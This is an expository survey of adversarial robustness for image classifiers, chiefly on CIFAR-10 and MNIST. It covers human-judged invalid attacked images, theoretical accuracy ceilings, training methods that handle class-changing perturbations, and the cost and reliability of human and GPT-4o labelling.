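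On CIFAR-10 nothing is forced yet. As far as this argument goes, a classifier could have the record network's robust accuracy of 73.7% and still agree with people about every altered picture. That figure comes from an attack, so the true $R$ may be lower, which would leave even more room. (The last row stretches the definition of $u$, because people put the ambiguous images in no class at all.)

With $u$ at 7.3%, each percentage point of robust accuracy above 92.7% forces errors on at least 1% of the test set. The human ceiling of $1-u$ therefore limits only classifiers that agree with people. Others can score above it, as the certified MNIST networks do.

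### Why the true share could be higher

Bartoldson and colleagues counted invalid images from one attack on one network, so $u$ may well be higher than 7.3%. AutoAttack stops changing an image once the network misclassifies it, even if further changes could make a frog look convincingly like a bird.

On MNIST at 0.4, redrawing digits by hand changed their class about 2.4 times as often as the automated search did. If a better search raised the CIFAR-10 figure in the same proportion, $u$ would be about 17% and the ceiling about 83%. This is only an illustration, since 8/255 leaves far less room for redrawing than 0.4 does. Even then, the record network's score would not force any errors, because that would require $u$ to exceed 26.3%.

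Tramèr and colleagues suggested a way to automate such a search on photographs. The changes that blend one CIFAR-10 class into another at 32/255 came from a network trained to resist only very small changes. An experimenter could use a similar network to push each test image towards every other class, as far as the perturbation limit allows, and show people the results. Any new success would raise $u$ and lower the ceiling. A failed search wouldn't raise the ceiling, because people have already found some class-changing images.

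### Distances between the classes

A perfect benchmark score is possible only if pictures with different labels are far enough apart. Two such pictures conflict if the budget allows both to be altered into the same picture. A classifier gives that altered picture a single label, so it fails on at least one of the originals. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, this happens exactly when the two pictures are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because the picture halfway between them is then within $\varepsilon$ of both.

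Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes). For every picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distances, and its last column gives half the smallest distance between two training pictures.

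| Pictures | Budget in the study | Closest pair, both from the training set | Closest pair, one from the test set | Budget at which training pictures start to conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

On CIFAR-10, conflicts between training images start at about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. On MNIST, they start above the usual budget of 0.3 but below 0.4.

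Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever all the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the budget is $r$. Write $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ for the set of all pictures of class $i$. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest picture,

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big).$$

A picture of a frog is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the frog class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer is still "frog".

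They also showed that ordinary networks can represent such a solution. They trained networks with access to the test set, which would invalidate a benchmark result but is acceptable for testing what is possible. Robust accuracy was 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, almost exactly the standard budget, 99.98% on MNIST at 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN at 0.031.

A benchmark score far above the human figure is therefore possible on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images exist no matter which classifier is tested. If the 99.99% is close to this network's true worst-case accuracy, the network must give the original label to an invalid image for about 7% of the test set.

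Classes can be far apart in a dataset even when a small change to an image can change its correct label. No two MNIST training digits from different classes are closer than 0.737, yet a person could turn about a quarter of the test digits into other digits with changes of at most 0.3. The measured distance leaves out these new digits because it depends only on the images in the dataset, which fill very little of the space of possible images.

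Yang and colleagues also noted that their theorem covers every image that could occur, while they measured only the images they had. A larger collection might contain closer pairs, though they expected such pairs to be rare because none had appeared in the test sets.

They used these results to argue that nothing inherent in the data forces a classifier to give up accuracy for robustness. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues does force this tradeoff, but its classes overlap, and the result requires an attacker's budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is about a seventh of the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes.

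Networks trained in the normal way did much worse, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the loss arose in going from training pictures to new ones. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of the test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the test figure of another robust network from 48.6% to 52.3%, though it didn't help every training method.

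### Counting the conflicts

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used conflicts between pictures to calculate a minimum error under attack for any classifier. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and at most 30 cats can be paired with dogs they conflict with, using each picture only once. Every classifier fails under attack on at least one picture in each pair, so its error is at least 30 out of 200, or 15%.

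Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here it costs nothing to move a cat onto a dog if the two conflict, and 1 if they don't. If $C$ is the lowest average cost, then

$$\text{minimum error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the example, 70 of the 100 cats have no partner, so $C = 0.7$ and the formula gives 15% again. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a classifier reaching this minimum always exists.

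Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to any number of classes. They gave each picture $v$ a weight $p_v$, its share of the dataset, and a number $q_v$, the probability that the classifier gets it right under the worst attack. They then looked for

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every group } e,$$

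where a group is a set of pictures from different classes that an attacker can turn into one and the same picture. The probabilities in a group can't add up to more than 1, because the classifier has to divide its answers for that shared picture among the classes.

Three-way conflicts can lower the best possible accuracy even when every pair of images already conflicts. Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a frog have equal weights, and every two of them conflict. If no single picture is within reach of all three, a classifier can choose at random between the two classes possible at each point and be right half the time. If one picture is within reach of all three, the best possible accuracy falls to a third.

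Real datasets have far too many possible groups to list. Dai and colleagues found that leaving out the large groups barely changed the result at the budgets people use, while combining the bounds for all pairs of classes gave a very loose bound.

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured show that no two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels conflict at 8/255. For those pictures, this method must therefore give a minimum error of zero and a best possible robust accuracy of 100%. Yang and colleagues reported that earlier transport estimates had also given a minimum error of zero at typical budgets. A ceiling of 100% doesn't explain why networks stop near 75%. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between trained networks and the best possible classifier grew with the budget, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap with many classes than with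 two.

Calculations of this kind treat the dataset as if it contained every picture in the world. The answer changes if the classes overlap. Bhagoji and colleagues worked this out for two classes that follow bell curves. In one dimension, suppose the class averages are $-2$ and $+2$ and both standard deviations are 1. The best classifier splits the line at zero and is wrong 2.3% of the time. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.5 can shift the averages to $-1.5$ and $+1.5$, which raises the minimum error to 6.7%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derived further bounds from the shape of each class's distribution, which must be known before the bounds can be applied to photographs.

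### Ceilings from estimated overlap

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated the shape and arrived at a much lower ceiling. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have when the same picture may belong to more than one class:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \max_k p(y = k \mid x)\big].$$

If 70% of the animals that look exactly like a blurred thumbnail are cats and the rest are dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. Zhang and Sun's example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind.

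Their calculation for CIFAR-10 ran roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how the pictures of each class are distributed, by placing a small cloud of probability around every known picture and adding up the clouds.
2. Spread the probability at each point evenly over the budget around it, which mixes the labels near the boundaries between classes.
3. Give every point its most probable class and find the new boundaries.
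4. Count everything within the budget of a boundary as lost. Elsewhere, count only the probability of the less likely classes.

At a budget of 2/255, this gave a ceiling of 67.49%. The best certified accuracy at that budget had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Zhang and Sun took this slow progress as support for their bound. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose distribution is known exactly, the ceiling was 85.72% and their certified network reached 84.24%.

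The CIFAR-10 ceiling at 2/255 is hard to reconcile with the record network's robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. A network that keeps its answer for every change up to 8/255 also keeps it for every change up to 2/255, so the record network's robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least six points above the ceiling. The network didn't train on the test pictures, so it can't have memorised them, and the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is less than one point.

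Zhang and Sun derived their bound for every possible classifier, whether or not anyone can certify it, so it also applies to the 73.71%, even though that figure comes from an attack and they compared their bound with proofs. Both numbers can be right only if AutoAttack missed a harmful change of at most 2/255 on more than 6% of the test pictures, even though it could search up to 8/255. This is unlikely for an adversarially trained network without any step that hides its gradients.

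A similar conflict arises without any attack. Zhang and Sun give Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. That would limit clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 96.9%, but undefended classifiers have reached 99.5%.

The most doubtful assumption is the estimated distribution. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and 50,000 training pictures give very little information about how densely each class fills a space that large. The result depends heavily on how wide the clouds are. Wide clouds from different classes will overlap even where the pictures are far apart, and the overlap counts as uncertainty about the label.

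Step 4 is also a problem, because counting both sides of every boundary as lost can overstate the unavoidable error. Suppose one class fills the line from 0 to 1, the other fills it from 1 to 2, and the budget is 0.75. The formula gives a ceiling of 33%, but a classifier that always outputs the first class has a robust accuracy of 50%, because it is right on every point in that class. The problem disappears with small budgets and well-spaced boundaries, and it is unclear how much it matters on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Spreading the probability in step 2 is harmless, because random noise within the budget is a weaker attack than the worst permitted change, so any error it forces is a real lower limit on the error under attack.

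Certified networks stay below 67.49%, but this is weak evidence for the bound, because the certification methods also lower their scores. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extended the approach to a looser kind of robustness, in which a classifier may fail on a small share of the changes within the budget. The minimum error for this looser kind is at least the minimum error for full robustness at a much smaller budget, so the resulting ceiling is less strict, and it rests on the same kind of estimate.

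Zhang and Sun knew of the argument that real datasets are well separated. They replied that photography and compression always lose information, so some pictures must have uncertain labels. That is surely true of some thumbnails, but it doesn't show that a third of the thumbnails are impossible to classify robustly.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Label errors in a test set limit accuracy even without an attack. If a test image of a cat is labeled "dog", a classifier that agrees with people is marked wrong on it at every perturbation budget. Northcutt and colleagues looked for such errors in widely used test sets in 2021. On CIFAR-10, label errors can't explain much of the missing robust accuracy, because a classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy disagrees with only 0.5% of the labels. More than 0.5% of the labels could be wrong only if the classifier had learned to repeat some of the mistakes,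 for example because the training labels contain them too.

Contradictory labels are worse because they limit every classifier, not only those that agree with people. If the same picture appears twice with different labels, no classifier can get both copies right. Yang and colleagues found one such picture in the SVHN training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three in Restricted ImageNet, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. They set these pictures aside, along with a few very noisy ones, before calculating the distances in the table. They set aside only three of the 73,257 pictures in the SVHN training set, so the effect on any score is tiny.

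People also disagree about pictures whose labels are not clearly wrong. Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected new human labels for CIFAR-10, known as CIFAR-10H. According to Zhang and Sun, more than a third of the pictures did not get the same label from everyone. A single dissenting answer is enough to count a picture in that third, so the figure does not mean that a third of the pictures are unreadable. If fifty people labelled every picture and each pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, about 40% of the pictures would have at least one dissenting label.

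Zhang and Sun also define a stricter kind of robustness, under which an image counts as a failure if there is any doubt about its label. More than a third of the images have doubtful labels, so the ceiling under this definition would be below 67% even without an attack. Classifiers have nevertheless reached 99.5% clean accuracy, and the conflict comes from the definition. A classifier can't match two different labels for the same image, but the benchmark assigns each image only one label and doesn't record whether people disagreed.

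Disagreement could still affect the human ceiling indirectly. A thumbnail that some people already take for a deer and others for a horse probably needs only a small change before most people switch their answer, so disputed pictures may make up a good part of $u$. The CIFAR-10H answers for the 727 invalid images would show how many of them people disagreed about before the attack.

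## Benchmarks and training methods that allow for changed labels

A robustness benchmark records an error whenever a classifier drops an image's original label, even if people have dropped it too. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed counting only the changes that leave the true label alone. They compare the classifier $f$ with a base classifier, which for photographs is human vision. With the labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$ in that role, an altered image $x'$ within the budget counts as a successful attack only if

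$$f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x') = \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

The first condition excludes images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. The second excludes images whose class the attack changed, so if an image of a frog now shows a bird, a classifier isn't penalised for outputting "bird".

The definition of Suggala and colleagues doesn't penalise a classifier that still outputs "frog" either. The one that Diochnos and colleagues recommended does, because it compares $f(x')$ with the new class. Under the Suggala definition, the certified MNIST network that kept its old answers on hand-altered digits would have made no errors on the digits that changed class. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes this definition as stronger than the alternatives, since an attack has to meet more conditions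 to succeed.

Suggala and colleagues used their definition to argue that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. In their example, points are spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2 and a gap of 2 between them. A point in the right square has a 70% chance of being labeled $+1$, and a point in the left square has a 70% chance of being labeled $-1$. The best classifier splits the plane halfway between the squares and is right 70% of the time.

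An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2 can push half of the points across the split. By the usual definition, this classifier's robust accuracy is 35%, while a classifier that always outputs $+1$ scores 50%. Under the new definition, pushing a point across the split doesn't count as an attack, because the best label changes there. The first classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 70%.

They proved that the usual definition is harmless if no permitted change crosses a class boundary. In 2018, they were unsure whether CIFAR-10 met this condition at the usual budgets. People later found 727 invalid images at 8/255, which suggests that the condition fails for some photographs, at least if attacked images count as pictures that a classifier should label correctly.

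### The missing oracle

The new definition still requires the true label of every altered image, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes such labels as usually unavailable. An attack that must preserve the label needs it at every step of its search. Some attacks that work without gradients try 5,000 to 10,000 versions of one image, far too many for people to label. Suggala and colleagues suggested using a network trained on plenty of labelled data as a stand-in, but the test is then only as reliable as that network's labels.

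People can check the final picture from each attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues did to get their filtered score of 79.49%. This only approximates the definition, because AutoAttack stopped searching once it fooled the network. Some of the 727 photographs they removed may also have a valid altered version that fools the network. Its robust accuracy is still 73.7% if all of them do, and at most 81.0% if none do. Narrowing this range would take an attack that rejects invalid images and keeps searching. Bartoldson and colleagues called for attacks that produce only valid images but didn't build one.

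### Training with changes that alter the class

Adversarial training, like the benchmark, relies on the original labels. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that when the perturbation budget in standard adversarial training doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attributed the drop to images such as an attacked frog that looks partly like a deer but is still labeled "frog".

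Ideally, they wrote, a network would keep its answer where people keep theirs, follow people where the class changes, and be free to answer anything where people can't name a class. Since nobody can label millions of images during training, they used two attacks that should each produce one kind of change. The budget grows during training, and up to 12/255 the network learns in roughly the usual way. After that, it alternates between two kinds of step:

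- For changes that alter the class, PGD attacks the picture with a budget of at least 16/255, which gives $x+\hat\delta$. The program then clips the change to the current budget. The network learns to give the clipped picture a mixture of two answers, $\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$, so it may lean towards the new class.
- For changes that keep the class, the attack raises the loss while keeping the picture similar to the original according to LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a network's internal features. The network learns to answer as it does on the untouched picture.

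With a WideResNet, the method reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 56.2% for the best earlier method that used no extra training data. Accuracy under two gradient-free attacks at 16/255 rose from 30.9% to 35.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at 85%.

The next table shows the effect of the special treatment on a smaller network. In the second row, the network learns to keep its original answer in both kinds of step, and the attack ignores LPIPS.

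| Training | Clean | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Gradient-free attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Without the special treatment | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

The special treatment raised clean accuracy by three points and slightly lowered both scores at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues hold that the gradient-free attack preserves the class, so by their standard the treatment didn't improve resistance to valid changes at that budget. The improvement over earlier methods at 16/255 must come from other parts of the training method, such as the gradually increasing budget.

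Addepalli and colleagues' method uses the network's own output in place of human labels, even though PGD optimized $x+\hat\delta$ to make that output wrong. The method therefore cannot distinguish an ordinary network error from a real change of class. Addepalli and colleagues also assumed that perturbations within 8/255 never change a CIFAR-10 label, so their method makes no allowance for invalid images at the benchmark's own budget.

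In their examples, low-contrast pictures changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, and their method's advantage was largest on high-contrast test pictures. These results suggest that low-contrast pictures are more at risk of changing class. A human study could test this by comparing the contrast of valid and invalid images.

### A separate budget for each picture

If some pictures change class under smaller perturbations than others, each could have its own perturbation budget in training. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) adjusts these budgets automatically. After a warm-up at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the program attacks each picture with slightly more than its current budget. The budget grows if the network still classifies the picture correctly, stays the same if the network withstands only an attack at the current budget, and shrinks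 if it fails both tests. The average budget settled at about 11/255.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 83.2% for a fixed budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, the comparison was with a fixed training budget of 16/255:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
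|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate budgets | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

(These attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that may end in any wrong class, so the scores aren't comparable with RobustBench's.)

The 13-point loss at 16/255 may have occurred because the network no longer keeps the original label when the perturbation has made it wrong, or because the network is simply less robust. Balaji and colleagues showed examples of pictures with small budgets that looked ambiguous and turned into another class at 16/255, but they had no human labels to show how common this was. The budget also shrinks whenever the network fails, so a picture can get a small budget just because it is hard for the network, even if people would still see the original class.

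They argued that a fixed budget of 8/255 makes some errors unavoidable, because a network that outputs "bird" for every image within that distance of a training picture will misclassify any deer that turn up there at test time. Yang and colleagues' measurements don't support this for CIFAR-10, where no test picture was closer than about 56/255 to a training picture with a different label. Images of deer that close to a bird picture are possible, but the test set doesn't seem to contain any.

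### Attacked pictures as mislabelled data

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, kept the budget fixed and changed the labels. They wanted to explain robust overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. Wrong labels in a training set can cause this kind of decline, and Dong and colleagues argued that attacks create such labels.

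Their argument treats the true label as a set of probabilities. Suppose that 90% of people would call an attacked picture a frog and 10% would call it something else. Adversarial training labels every such picture "frog", so about 10% of the labels differ from what a randomly chosen person would say. In general, the share of wrong labels is at least about

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big\|P(\tilde Y \mid x') - P(Y \mid x')\big\|_{TV},$$

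where $\tilde Y$ is the inherited label, $Y$ is the true one, and the norm is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labels. By this measure, a picture can contribute label noise while nearly everyone still recognises it. The noise can therefore be much more common than invalid images.

Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures once, at budgets up to 16/255, and then trained a network on them normally. The network clearly overfitted at the larger budgets. Random noise of up to 80/255 did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the labels still being correct. But an attack also adds patterns that networks respond to and people ignore, and these might cause overfitting even if every label were still correct.

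To fix this, they trained one network adversarially and used its output on the attacked pictures, softened and mixed with the original label, as the target for a second network. They used a validation set to choose how much to soften the output and in what proportions to mix it with the label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.4% and ended at 41.4% with standard adversarial training. With the new labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%.

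The method clearly reduces overfitting, but that doesn't prove that the new labels are closer to the ones people would give. The first network learned from inherited labels, and nobody collected human labels for comparison. Softer labels can also help training in other ways, such as by preventing overconfidence.

### Training on digits that changed class

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* used the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 altered MNIST digits and asked ten people to label them. The most common answer for each digit became its training label. For comparison, the study also trained on labels supplied by the algorithm.

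They tested each network on 100 digits attacked with PGD at 0.3 and on the 100 hand-altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues published. The last column shows how often each network agreed with people on the hand-altered digits.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.3 | Hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
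| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

A network that always kept the original label would agree with people on roughly 43% of the hand-altered digits, assuming the digits are split evenly between the two budgets Tramèr and colleagues used. The adversarially trained network beat this baseline by only about 15 points.

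Training on the two kinds of example one after the other worked badly because the network lost much of the robustness it had learned. Training on both together lowered the score under PGD by about 10 points and raised the score on the altered digits by 13. With only 100 test images of each kind, either difference could easily be several points smaller or larger. The scores also fluctuated during training, at one point reaching 87% under PGD and 76% on the altered digits. That would be nearly as robust as the adversarially trained network and much closer to people, but choosing the best moment by test results overstates how well a method works.

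The researchers calculated that joint training gives the best overall score if between 43% and 90% of the attacks a network faces change the image's true class. People judged only about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set invalid after AutoAttack, and if a similar share applied to digits, ordinary adversarial training would score higher. The joint training results suggest that a few hundred human labels can reduce some of the conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had also found that adding rotated and shifted digits reduced some of it.

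### How to ask people about attacked pictures

All of these training methods would be easier to judge if researchers routinely collected human answers. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, published a procedure and free software for doing this online. They designed it for attacks without a norm budget, such as recolouring part of a photograph, and it measures whether people notice the change. Each study runs as follows:

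1. Recruit people through a paid survey site at about £9 an hour for an 18-minute task. The site selects people who report fluent English and normal colour vision, without telling them the criteria, so nobody can lie in order to qualify.
2. Test colour vision with five pictures, all of which the person must get right. Then show six pairs of photographs in which one has been edited, and require at least five correct answers.
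3. Show 50 untouched and 50 attacked photographs, drawn at random, and six attention checks. For each photograph, the person chooses a rating from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
4. Exclude anyone who fails two or more attention checks.
5. Test whether the average ratings of untouched and attacked photographs are within 0.2 of each other.

The last step uses an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the averages are more than 0.2 apart. An attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference instead, and a small study may miss one that exists. A statistical model also accounts for different people seeing different pictures.

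To choose a sample size, Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million smaller studies for each of their first three attacks and found that 50 participants gave stable averages. They tested six attacks on 346 people, and all six failed. Average ratings were between 0.6 and 1.0 for untouched photographs and between −0.5 and −1.7 for attacked ones. The screening mattered because about a hundred applicants failed the colour test despite reporting normal colour vision, though some were probably just careless.

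Ratings of this kind don't show how many images are invalid. A validity study could keep the recruitment, screening and random order but ask people which class each image shows, with "none of these" as an option. Each person should see only one version of an image. The sample size would also have to change, because the study would estimate the share of images that are invalid. If that share is near 7%, about 625 randomly chosen test images would give a margin of error of two percentage points.

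If five people label each attacked version and five others label each clean version, the study requires 6,250 labels, which 63 people could provide by labelling about 100 pictures each. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a 50-person study at about £215, so this one might cost around £270. Cost is therefore not a good reason to leave out human labels when testing a new classifier.

### New classifiers and convenient excuses

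Researchers would need to repeat such a study for each new classifier, because a fixed list of removed photographs favours the network it was made for. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 network withstands the attack on 7,500 test images, 129 more than the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but 400 of those 7,500 are on their list of 727 removed photographs. The new network would score 76.6% on the remaining 9,273, below the older one's 79.5%. If people instead found 650 invalid images among the new network's own failures and removed those, its score would be 80.2%.

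Making a new list of invalid examples for each network creates a different problem, because every failure judged invalid benefits the defender. If the record network's makers had excluded half of its 2,629 errors, its score would have risen to 84.9%. They could do this honestly, since a researcher who has stared at a blurred image of a cat for a minute, knowing that the network classified it as a dog, may well start to see a dog.

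Blind labelling removes much of this risk. Independent labellers would judge a mix of pictures that the network got right and wrong, without knowing its answers or which pictures had been altered. The researchers should set the rule for calling a picture invalid before they see any answers, and use the clean versions to identify pictures that people couldn't recognize even before they were altered.

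Blind labelling can't correct for an attack that stopped too early. A defence might steer AutoAttack towards unreadable pictures even though valid ones within the perturbation budget would also fool the model. Evaluators should attack the same photograph again and look for a valid change before excusing a failure.

### Language models as judges

A model that can read images would be much cheaper than a panel of people. Fazlija and colleagues gave the rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and estimated that judging 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90. The table compares GPT-4o's ratings with people's. The last column gives the share of attacked pictures that GPT-4o rated as modified.

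| Attack | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Detected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolouring) | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| cAdv (recolouring) | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| DiffAttack (image generator) | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| ACA (image generator) | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv (recolouring) | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| AdvPP (image generator) | −0.52 | +0.50 | 29% |

GPT-4o also rated 96% of the untouched photographs as real. It agreed well with people on obvious changes but poorly on the subtlest ones, which people tended to rate as modified and the model as real. Automatic measures of image quality did worse. NCF ranked as the best attack on these measures combined, although people found its changes the easiest to spot. Even the best single measure rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings, which is a reason for caution about training methods that rely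 on a formula for visual similarity.

GPT-4's answers in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues are closer to a test of validity, because GPT-4 had to name the class. It recognised 44% of the attacked pictures, compared with 64% for the average person. If GPT-4 had been the only judge, 1,469 pictures would have counted as invalid, and the record network's filtered score would have been 86.4% instead of 79.5%. Using a judge that recognises attacked pictures less well than people do makes a defence look better than it is.

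Both models are old, and newer ones may match human judgments more closely. But the judge is also a neural network, and an attack on one network often affects others. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the benchmark will leave out the failures it is supposed to count. Researchers could let a model sort the easy pictures, but they would need to check a random sample of its decisions, including pictures it classified as valid, against blind human labels.
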